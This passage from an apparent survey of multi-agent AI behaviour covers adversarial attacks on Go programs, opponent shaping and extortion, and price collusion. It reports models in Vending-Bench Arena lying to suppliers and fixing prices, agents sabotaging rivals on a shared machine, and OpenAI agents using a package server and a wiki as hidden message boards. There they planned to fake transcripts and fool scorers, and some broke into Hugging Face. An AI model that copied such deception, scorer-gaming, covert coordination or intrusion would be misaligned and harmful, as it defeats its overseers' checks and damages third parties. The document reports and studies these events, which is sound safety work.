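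Another system, Rainbow Teaming, searched for prompts that would make a target model respond unsafely, and used a classifier to score the responses. The search also found prompts that caused the classifier to mark safe responses as unsafe. These ineffective prompts filled the system's archive until the team replaced the scores with a judge that compared responses.

In hide-and-seek, the hiders eventually learned to counter surfing. But the judges in these two systems were not learning to resist, so the designers had to find countermeasures themselves.

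### Competition as a bug-finder

Agents that find flaws during training can also help designers, who can then fix the flaws before they do any harm. Lehman and colleagues call this "unintended debugging". An evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert found a bug that gave it almost unlimited points, which even the game's original developers had not known about. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a system for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck and almost immediately got near-perfect scores, because the controllers were applying forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed and it recorded no force at all. Feldt went on to develop ideas for testing software with evolution, which helped start a new field of software engineering.

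Neither of these cases needed a learning opponent. Competition can keep agents searching for new strategies, because their opponents learn to counter the ones that already work. Box surfing is good evidence for this, because the designers had missed the flaw and thought the game had no new strategies left to find.

However, bug-finding only helps if someone notices the bug. The StarCraft II researchers saw rewards rising and thought training was going to plan until they looked at what the agents were doing. Scores are even less informative when two learning teams face each other. Baker and colleagues warn that reward then cannot reliably show whether both sides are improving or have stagnated. They also tracked how far objects moved, but surfing increased the movement of boxes only slightly. Lehman and colleagues advise watching the behaviour regularly and looking for loopholes as an adversary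 would.

A long run without new exploits is also weak evidence that none remain. The standard hide-and-seek model took about 34 hours of training to learn ramp defence, and a designer who stopped there would have missed surfing. Better search can find flaws that weaker search missed, with or without opponents. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that stayed on the first level of the NetHack dungeon but appeared to reach the Oracle, a character found deep in the dungeon, in an unprecedented 40 percent of attempts. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, then waited until another monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this trick in the same environment.

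Repairs can also start a contest between the agents and their designers. The digital-evolution researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying while it ran. When he randomised the inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and then reproduced faster outside it. He succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment. In another case, physicists who used evolution to search for new forms of carbon patched their model after it allowed every atom to occupy the same point, but ended the collaboration when the next result broke another physical law.

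The case for using competition to find bugs is therefore strongest in a simulation that designers can watch, patch and restart. Dharna and colleagues doubt that repeated retraining can reliably prevent exploits nobody has foreseen, and finding them on real equipment can be expensive. When a lone agent learned to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, it kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under mechanical strain. The reactor's physicists were impressed but asked the team not to use that strategy again in case it broke the machine.

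## How agents exploit one another

An agent's policy can contain flaws, just as a simulator can, and another agent that encounters it often enough may learn to exploit them. In hide-and-seek, both teams kept learning, so each could learn to counter the other's tricks. An agent whose training has ended can't do this, so a trick that beats it once will probably keep working.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a policy is how much the best possible opponent gains against it, compared with what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. For a policy π in a two-player zero-sum game,

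exploitability(π) = max U(π′, π) − v

Here U(π′, π) is the expected return of an opponent that plays π′ against π, the maximum is over all the opponent's possible policies, and v is the opponent's return when both sides play perfectly. The policy π stays fixed while the opponent adapts to it, and the opponent policy that reaches the maximum is the best response.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so that v is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always makes the same move can expect these returns:

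- **Rock:** 0.25 − 0.25 = 0
- **Paper:** 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25
- **Scissors:** 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25

The best response to the rock-heavy agent is always to play paper, and the agent's exploitability is 0.25 points per game. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, and one that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. A best response can itself be easy to exploit. Always playing paper beats the rock-heavy agent on average, but it loses every game to an opponent that notices and plays scissors.

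Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, so nobody can calculate a best response to a Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained an adversary against one fixed program and measured how often the adversary won. The best response must do at least as well as any adversary they found, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. If a win counts 1, a loss counts 0, and the players take each colour equally often, v is 0.5. An adversary that wins 97 percent of its games therefore shows that the program's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. An adversary that fails shows much less, because a better one may exist.

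A lower bound also doesn't show how hard the attack was to find. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds three practical measures: how much computing power it takes to train a winning adversary, whether the program can avoid losing by searching further ahead, and whether it makes losing blunders that a human would avoid.

### Adversarial policies

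An adversarial policy is trained to make a particular opponent play badly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play to wrestle, take penalty kicks, and run past a blocker. In the running game, the adversarial blocker collapsed into odd positions on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The blocker won about 86 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of the time, so the blocker had been winning through what the runner observed rather than by physically obstructing it.

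These runners were clumsier than people, so their weakness might have come from poor training, and better agents might not share it. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. KataGo learned by self-play, and it picks moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of positions it examines per move, called visits, controls how strongly it plays.

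The adversary trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo. Its training data included only its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could query KataGo's network while planning to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not read the weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first successful attack relied on the scoring rules KataGo was trained to use, which give a player no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even stones that human players would agree are dead. The adversary secured one corner and left a few hopeless stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, apparently treating the game as won, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary won because KataGo got no points for the area containing those stones.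 It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. The rules worked as written, so the flaw was in KataGo's policy, not the environment.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the repaired KataGo, they got a different attack, which has held up much better. In this cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before it loses the ring, sometimes until the move before. The cyclic attack won 97.3 percent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond the best human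 players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attack still won 72 percent of 50 games.

Amateurs can beat this adversary, even though it beats KataGo. People can also learn its attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including some in which the bot had a nine-stone head start. The adversary also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played, so the weakness is probably not unique to KataGo.

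Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each time by training new adversaries against the defended program.

| Defence | What a new adversary achieved |
|---|---|
| **Training on cyclic positions collected by hand** | 91 percent wins at 512 visits with a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing; 56 percent at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack on a later version |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence in turn** | 81 percent at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096; another adversary won 42 percent at 65,536 |
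| **A different type of neural network, the vision transformer** | 78 percent at 65,536 visits |

Training the adversary that won 81 percent of its games took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program it beat. After the nine rounds, that program could reliably beat all the earlier adversaries, so defending against a known attack works. But what it had learned did not carry over to rings of a slightly different size or shape, which human players find no harder to handle. The defences did make attacks more difficult. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that one attack on KataGo's December 2023 network won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536.

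Self-play is a plausible cause, as Tseng and colleagues suggest, because a program that plays only itself never meets an opponent that would exploit its blind spots. Larger and more varied sets of attacks might fix this, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times the resources needed to learn to defend against them. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern in games with more than two parties, where defences that helped against one set of attackers failed when the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their number.

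### Shaping another learner

An agent can also take advantage of how an opponent learns. Even if the opponent's current policy is sound, the rule it uses to update that policy is predictable, so the agent can steer the updates. Exploitability does not measure this weakness because it holds the opponent's policy fixed.

The best-known method is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which Foerster, Chen and colleagues published in 2017. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two agents and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other agent would stay as it is. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take a learning step of its own,

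Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where η is the size of the step, and adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the first agent can gain by changing what the second one learns.

LOLA's first results were benign. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and defecting. Defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned something like tit for tat, which cooperates for as long as the other player does, because each agent's learning took into account that this would teach the other to cooperate.

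The same ability allows extortion. Let mutual cooperation pay each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player who cooperated gets 0. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player can force a fixed relation between the two long-run scores, whatever the other player does. One such strategy cooperates with these probabilities, depending on the previous round:

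- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if the extorter cooperated and the other player defected
- 7/26 if the extorter defected and the other player cooperated
- 0 if both defected

Under this strategy, the extorter's gain above 1, the score for mutual defection, is always three times the other player's. If the other player always cooperates, the share c of rounds in which the extorter cooperates satisfies c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11. The extorter then averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and the other player averages (7 × 3)/11, or about 1.91. Their gains above 1 are about 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. If the other player always defects, both end up with 1.

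A learner that maximizes only its own score will therefore learn to cooperate fully, because doing so earns it 1.91 instead of 1. It would get 3 if both players cooperated, but it can't reach that score by changing its own play while the extorter keeps the same strategy. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that discovered this kind of extortion by itself. Their method treats a whole match, including the opponent's learning, as a single step in a longer game, and rewards the agent for its total score over many such steps. Unlike LOLA, it needs no formula for the opponent's update and can plan more than one update ahead.

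Extortion depends on a compliant victim. Two extorters who meet end up defecting permanently, and each gets a payoff of 1. People also tend to resist extortion. When Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had volunteers play against extorting programs, many gave up some of their own earnings to punish the program, which ended up earning less than generous programs did. A simple learning algorithm does not resist in this way unless its designers build that in.

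Tests on language models are recent and mostly small. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one language-model agent across many of its opponent's updates. The agent learned to steer its opponent towards outcomes that favoured the agent in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games, and towards better joint outcomes in cooperative games. These were short matrix games with a few possible moves, so the results show that such shaping is possible but don't show that commercial agents do it.

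The weights of a deployed model usually stay fixed during a conversation or task, which limits shaping in this strict sense. A rival can still change the model's context, most simply by lying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tests how well Claude models cope with this. A model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict the truth, but nobody told the model that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. The lying scout was a script with nothing to gain, so the test measures vulnerability rather than exploitation, but a competing agent would have a reason to exploit the same vulnerability.

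### Free-riding under a team reward

Agents on the same team can also exploit each other by leaving the work to their teammates. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues described this "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks* (2017), which studied pairs of agents that received one shared reward. Once one agent had learned something useful, the other's exploration tended to get in its way and lower the team's score, so the second agent learned to do little.

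Strictly speaking, this lazy agent exploits nobody, because both agents receive the same reward and the lazy one would earn more if they learned to work together. It learned the wrong behavior from a noisy signal. Free-riding requires effort to carry a penalty for the individual. Suppose four language-model agents each receive the team's pass rate as a reward, minus a small penalty for the text they write. If one agent's contribution would raise the pass rate from 0.90 to 0.92 but add 0.05 to its own penalty, that agent earns more by writing nothing, even though the contribution would raise each agent's reward by 0.02 before penalties, or 0.08 in total.

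The remedy in *Value-Decomposition Networks* is to learn a separate value for each agent's actions, such that the values add up to the team's:

Q(team) = Q₁ + Q₂

An agent can then improve its own part without having to pick it out of the team's total. But a sum cannot represent a reward that agents can only get by acting together. If a door opens only when two agents push together, the reward is 1 when both push and 0 otherwise. If the agents' values add up to the correct reward when both push and when only one pushes, they add up to −1 when neither pushes, but the correct reward is 0. Later methods therefore combine the agents' values in more flexible ways.

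Language-model teams have the same problem. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so an agent that wrote only "looks good" in a successful team rollout gets as much credit as the agent that solved the problem. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studied teams in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning, and found that training often left one agent contributing almost nothing. This happened partly because the training formula averaged over the number of turns, which favoured shorter exchanges. The remedies included measuring how much each turn influenced what followed and letting the reasoning agent discard unhelpful text and start again.

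Rewarding each agent for its own contribution creates different incentives. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects this to encourage agents to claim credit deceptively and to obscure their work so that teammates cannot take credit for it. This is a forecast rather than a finding, but the incentive is clear when agents can read one another's code and only the best contribution is rewarded.

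### Pricing algorithms that collude

When agents cooperate too well, outsiders may pay for it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two simple learning programs in charge of competing firms in a simulated market. Each program chose from 15 prices, could see only the previous round's prices, and learned by trial and error which choices led to more profit over time. The programs could not exchange messages, and nothing in their design mentioned the other firm's interests. The researchers measured the outcome by

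Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the firms price like a single monopolist. Δ usually came out between 0.7 and 0.9. It fell as the number of firms grew, but with four firms it was still above one half.

High prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and both prices rose back to the old level over the next several rounds. The program that cut first usually ended up worse off, so the programs had in effect learned to punish undercutting, as human cartels do to hold together.

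Critics doubt how much of this would happen in a real market. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds before their behavior stabilized, and a firm would lose a great deal of money in the meantime. They also faced copies of themselves in a market that never changed. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) showed that prices end up much closer to competitive levels if the programs also work out what they would have earned at prices they didn't choose. Some field evidence suggests that the problem can occur in real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software, and found that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer who used the software from changes in pricing patterns, and they could not see what the programs had learned.

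The objection about learning time largely disappears with language models, because they start with knowledge of price wars. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each had the goal of maximising its own profit and all paid the same wholesale price. In the textbook version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller and competition drives the price down to cost. Given a private channel, the agents agreed on explicit price floors by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list of offers. Some of this coordination may come from using copies of one model, which tend to reason alike, so different models might coordinate less easily. Collusion without messages would also be harder to prosecute, since competition law generally looks for an agreement.

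### Cartels and lies in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, different models compete against each other. Each agent runs its own machine at the same location, negotiates with suppliers by message, and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Futurism reported that the price-fixing by Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned earlier took place there, and later models have been more inventive.

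In a July 2026 run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that no agent sell drinks below $2.15, when all the agents were paying $1.50 a bottle. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Sol had proposed colluding against customers, but its customers paid one cent less than the agreed minimum, and the proposal harmed the agents that had accepted it.

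Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the Arena, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also reports that it invented quotes from rival suppliers to get better terms and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It noted that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour. A good result on that audit evidently did not guarantee that the model would treat competitors fairly when profit was the only goal.

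Anthropic has linked the earlier misconduct to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* quotes the company as saying this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8, which behaved better but earned less, fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

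The before-and-after comparison supports Anthropic's account but does not show that the training was the only cause. Anderson writes that the bad behaviour disappeared once the training was gone. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the deception and power-seeking disappeared, but that the model still joined price cartels, though less often. Opus 4.6 had formed its cartel before Opus 4.7 existed, although it may have had similar training, since Anthropic mentioned Opus 4.7 only as an example. GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, also proposed a cartel. The instruction to make as much money as possible may be enough to produce some collusion, and the extra training may have made it more frequent and added the lies.

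Some of the lying returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model telling a supplier about a cheaper distributor that did not exist, and planning to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In the Arena, against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. Anthropic had said after Opus 4.8 that it was working on training to restore business ability without the misconduct, so newer training could have caused the lying to return, but the published results do not isolate its effect.

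Mowshowitz raises a different doubt, that a model may recognise the simulation as an obvious test and treat a lie to a supplier as a move in a game, like a lie to an ally in Diplomacy. On this view, learning how models trade would take a realistic business, since the Arena shows only how they play a game. But an owner would then have to rely on the model always telling a game from real business. Mowshowitz also suspects that removing the adversarial training made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. If so, developers face a difficult choice, because training that makes an agent hard to exploit can also teach it how to exploit others.

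### Agents with conflicting instructions

Agents can also end up fighting when nobody has trained or told them to compete. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model one program on a shared machine, and each copy had to translate it into a different programming language. None knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran this experiment 120 times for each of several models, and each run lasted four hours.

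With every model, the agents soon interpreted the interference as deliberate obstruction. They locked one another out of the machine, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. They exploited their shared access more than any weakness in another agent's policy. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In other runs, agents realized that their rivals were following conflicting instructions, removed the harmful code, left written apologies, and asked for a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce.

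That figure makes the newest model look more peaceful than it was, since some of those truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action sooner. Human colleagues probably would not have written software to sabotage each other, as the agents did, but the set-up was extreme and might have made people quarrel too. The three agents had powerful access, instructions that could not all be carried out, and no manager to ask.

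In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a tournament to decide which language to use, based on which gave the fastest program. The agents had invented their own proxy reward, and the one working in Rust, a language known for speed, tried to influence how it was measured. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to "be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the losing agents gave up the rewrites that their users had asked for.

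## How agents meant to be separate came to share cheats

In Anthropic's experiment, three copies of a model, each unaware of the others, met on a shared machine and fought. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were also supposed to work alone found one another through a shared server, and most of them cooperated. They traded ways to cheat on their tasks, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

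Most of the detail comes from two reports released on the same day in August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the main events from the agents' messages and transcripts, which include each agent's private reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

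### A note in a package server

OpenAI runs each agent in its own container, a sealed-off computing environment. Many tasks require extra software, so the company let agents install packages from an internal server running Artifactory. Many agents used this server with the same login, and it did not keep their activity separate. Agents could therefore use the server to pass information to each other, though nobody had built it for that purpose.

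On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent kept working on the task and tried to reach the internet through the package server. It failed, but left a file on the server. On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

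Starting the next day, other agents probing the server found notes like this and added their own. The shared login already let agents write files, so this first message board did not require a break-in. The first note asked for missing data, but agents soon posted cheats too. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. A month later, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator rights over the server and passed credentials and commands to one another.

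The agents' traffic brought the server down on July 4. Staff found the break-in and replaced the server by July 6, which erased the messages. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Evaluations restarted on July 7, and by July 8 agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names.

These were new rollouts, and the agent that started the main July board seems to have worked out the method for itself, although Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the agents as re-creating their board. They may have kept a habit from earlier training. One of the models had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea more likely to occur to it. Clearing a server would not remove such a habit, because it deletes what agents have written there without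 changing the models' weights.

### The July evaluation

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent gets a target program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, no other route counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, and many ran for days.

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI calls it its "internal-only research model", and Wijk and colleagues call it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The two descriptions match, since in both reports an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack and the public model GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role.

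OpenAI had switched off important safeguards because the evaluation was supposed to measure everything the models could do. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work, and without the instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary tests after the incident, restoring the product's instructions and surrounding software made a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. But even a very low rate could matter in a run of this size, because it took only one agent to start the main board.

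### Why impossible tasks mattered

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. The flaw it had to use could never reveal the flag, because it affected only data that the target program threw away. The agent had noticed early on that it could create folders on the package server. Seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it used a folder name to ask for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

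OpenAI reviewed its evaluations and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that can't solve their task keep searching instead of submitting an answer and stopping, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

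Some of the 198 tasks that no model solved may be hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22 percent that OpenAI never saw solved. The estimate may be too high. Models may also have obtained correct flags for some impossible tasks by other routes, in which case some tasks counted as solved are undetected hacks.

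### A scorer that did not exist

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested how ExploitGym generated its flags. Another agent later confirmed the idea by comparing a predicted flag with a real one. From then on, any agent on the board could work out its flag without breaking into its target. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had worked out.

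Most of them seem to have held back because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. They concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents called those that had seen their predicted flag "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to detect where it first appeared. Some warned newcomers not to look. For the next few days, most of the work on the board went into trying to fool this nonexistent check.

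The agents found a way to exploit their real proxy reward within hours, then spent days trying to exploit a stricter one that they mistakenly believed existed. They expected someone to check their work and responded by trying to falsify the evidence, although designers sometimes hope that expecting a check will make agents behave better.

Wijk and colleagues saw no general way around the scorer emerge by July 13, when their study period ended. They did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions, so some agents may still have submitted the predicted flag and passed. Any points gained this way would have come from the discovery made in the first few hours and would not have required the deception that followed.

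### Division of labour

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over as the main organiser. It decided to delegate work rather than "own everything", and issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients split up their assignments and passed them on. The work followed three main approaches.

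| Approach | What the agents hoped to gain | How far they got by July 13 |
|---|---|---|
| **Replace the target** with a version that the intended flaw could break | A flag capture that looked legitimate | They built modified targets and stored them on the package server, but OpenAI found no sign that any task loaded one |
| **Tamper with their own transcripts** | A capture that looked legitimate and, if they could change old entries, no trace of having seen the flag earlier | About 7 percent of the transcripts contain faked tool outputs, all of them apparently small tests; nobody seems to have changed an old entry |
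| **Tamper with the scoring** | Both of these | They learned the beginning of the command that starts the scorer, but found no general way to fool it |

The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared files, and posted HOLD to stop others from changing something or VETO to block a plan. When the main list of messages grew too long, some set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, a few began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered.

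Agents can share a custom without one having copied it from another. An agent created the first mailbox on July 9, but it went unused. About five hours later a different agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and other agents started using its version. Copies of one model working on similar problems tend to have similar ideas, so finding the same trick in two transcripts does not prove that one agent learned it from the other.

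About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to say how much of this activity helped the agents and how much distracted them. But a single agent could not have run some of the experiments, because an agent stops running once it submits and so can never watch its own work being scored. With the board, agents could leave behind small programs that reported to the others once scoring began. Most attempts failed or revealed little, but one exposed the part of the scorer's command mentioned in the table.

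### Agents that risked their own task

A program left behind in this way could interfere with scoring and make its author fail. Other experiments were riskier. To test whether a modified target would load, an agent had to shut down its real one and could not get it back. Organisers appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left.

One agent agreed to try to force its container to restart. It announced the test and never posted again, and its transcript ends there. The others waited about ten minutes, then warned everyone not to repeat it. Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to take down its target and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A decided to go ahead, although the investigators could not confirm that it did.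 In a similar case, an organiser approved the test only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath".

Several volunteers described their actions as altruistic, but many also thought they had little to lose. One that still had a very large budget reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". This reasoning rested on the false belief about the scorer, because a poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting its flag. Agents that saw a real risk to their own task could be less willing. The agent that first proposed leaving reporting programs behind deleted its own program minutes before submitting, because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others.

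Although each agent had its own task and no team reward for helping others, Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free-riding, in which agents leave the shared work to others and pursue only their own tasks. Training may explain this. OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit carried over to channels it had never approved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

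The board's users hoped to find the scorer's code, or records of other ExploitGym runs, on Hugging Face. On July 10 an agent found and shared working login credentials that some Hugging Face users had exposed online. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. After a second agent repeated this and posted the method, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in.

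By that afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of its data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that appeared to be leading the attack, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

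OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to look for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues used a language model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The labels included interest in the scorer for 97 agents and interest in solutions or other agents' records for 89. The main motive was labeled as the scorer for about 60 agents and as solutions or records for about 30. Nobody checked these labels closely. Still, many agents were already convinced that their task had no solution, which makes the scorer the more plausible target.

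Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but few held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third had gained access to someone's email account and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had asked complied. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

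### What the investigators did not examine

OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation at June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence dates from July 7 or later. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for the first notes in May and for a further break-in on July 19. The agents in that break-in ran a different internal model and had probably never exchanged messages with the earlier agents, but they found material the earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator rights.

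Wijk and colleagues also did not assess how training produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked, how far the security damage extended, or how OpenAI handled the incident. They could not run the internal research model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

The researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-pieces long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The message counts are more reliable than the labels for motives and reasoning, because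 the labels depend on Sol's judgement.

### A public wiki

OpenAI agents also communicated outside the company's systems. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents made in May and June 2026 on DseWiki, a German-language site about programming. The edits went undetected until late August. *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (TechSpot, 2026), citing Reuters, says that the agents used the site to share answers and methods of evasion. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used the wiki to coordinate, but it stayed quiet about this for weeks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026).

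These edits began in the same month as the first board on the package server. It is unclear from the news reports whether the same training runs produced both, but several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had been improvising various message boards since at least May. OpenAI could erase the board on its own server in a day, but it does not control DseWiki, where any agent with internet access could read what the others had written. The site's volunteers and readers also had to put up with thousands of irrelevant edits.

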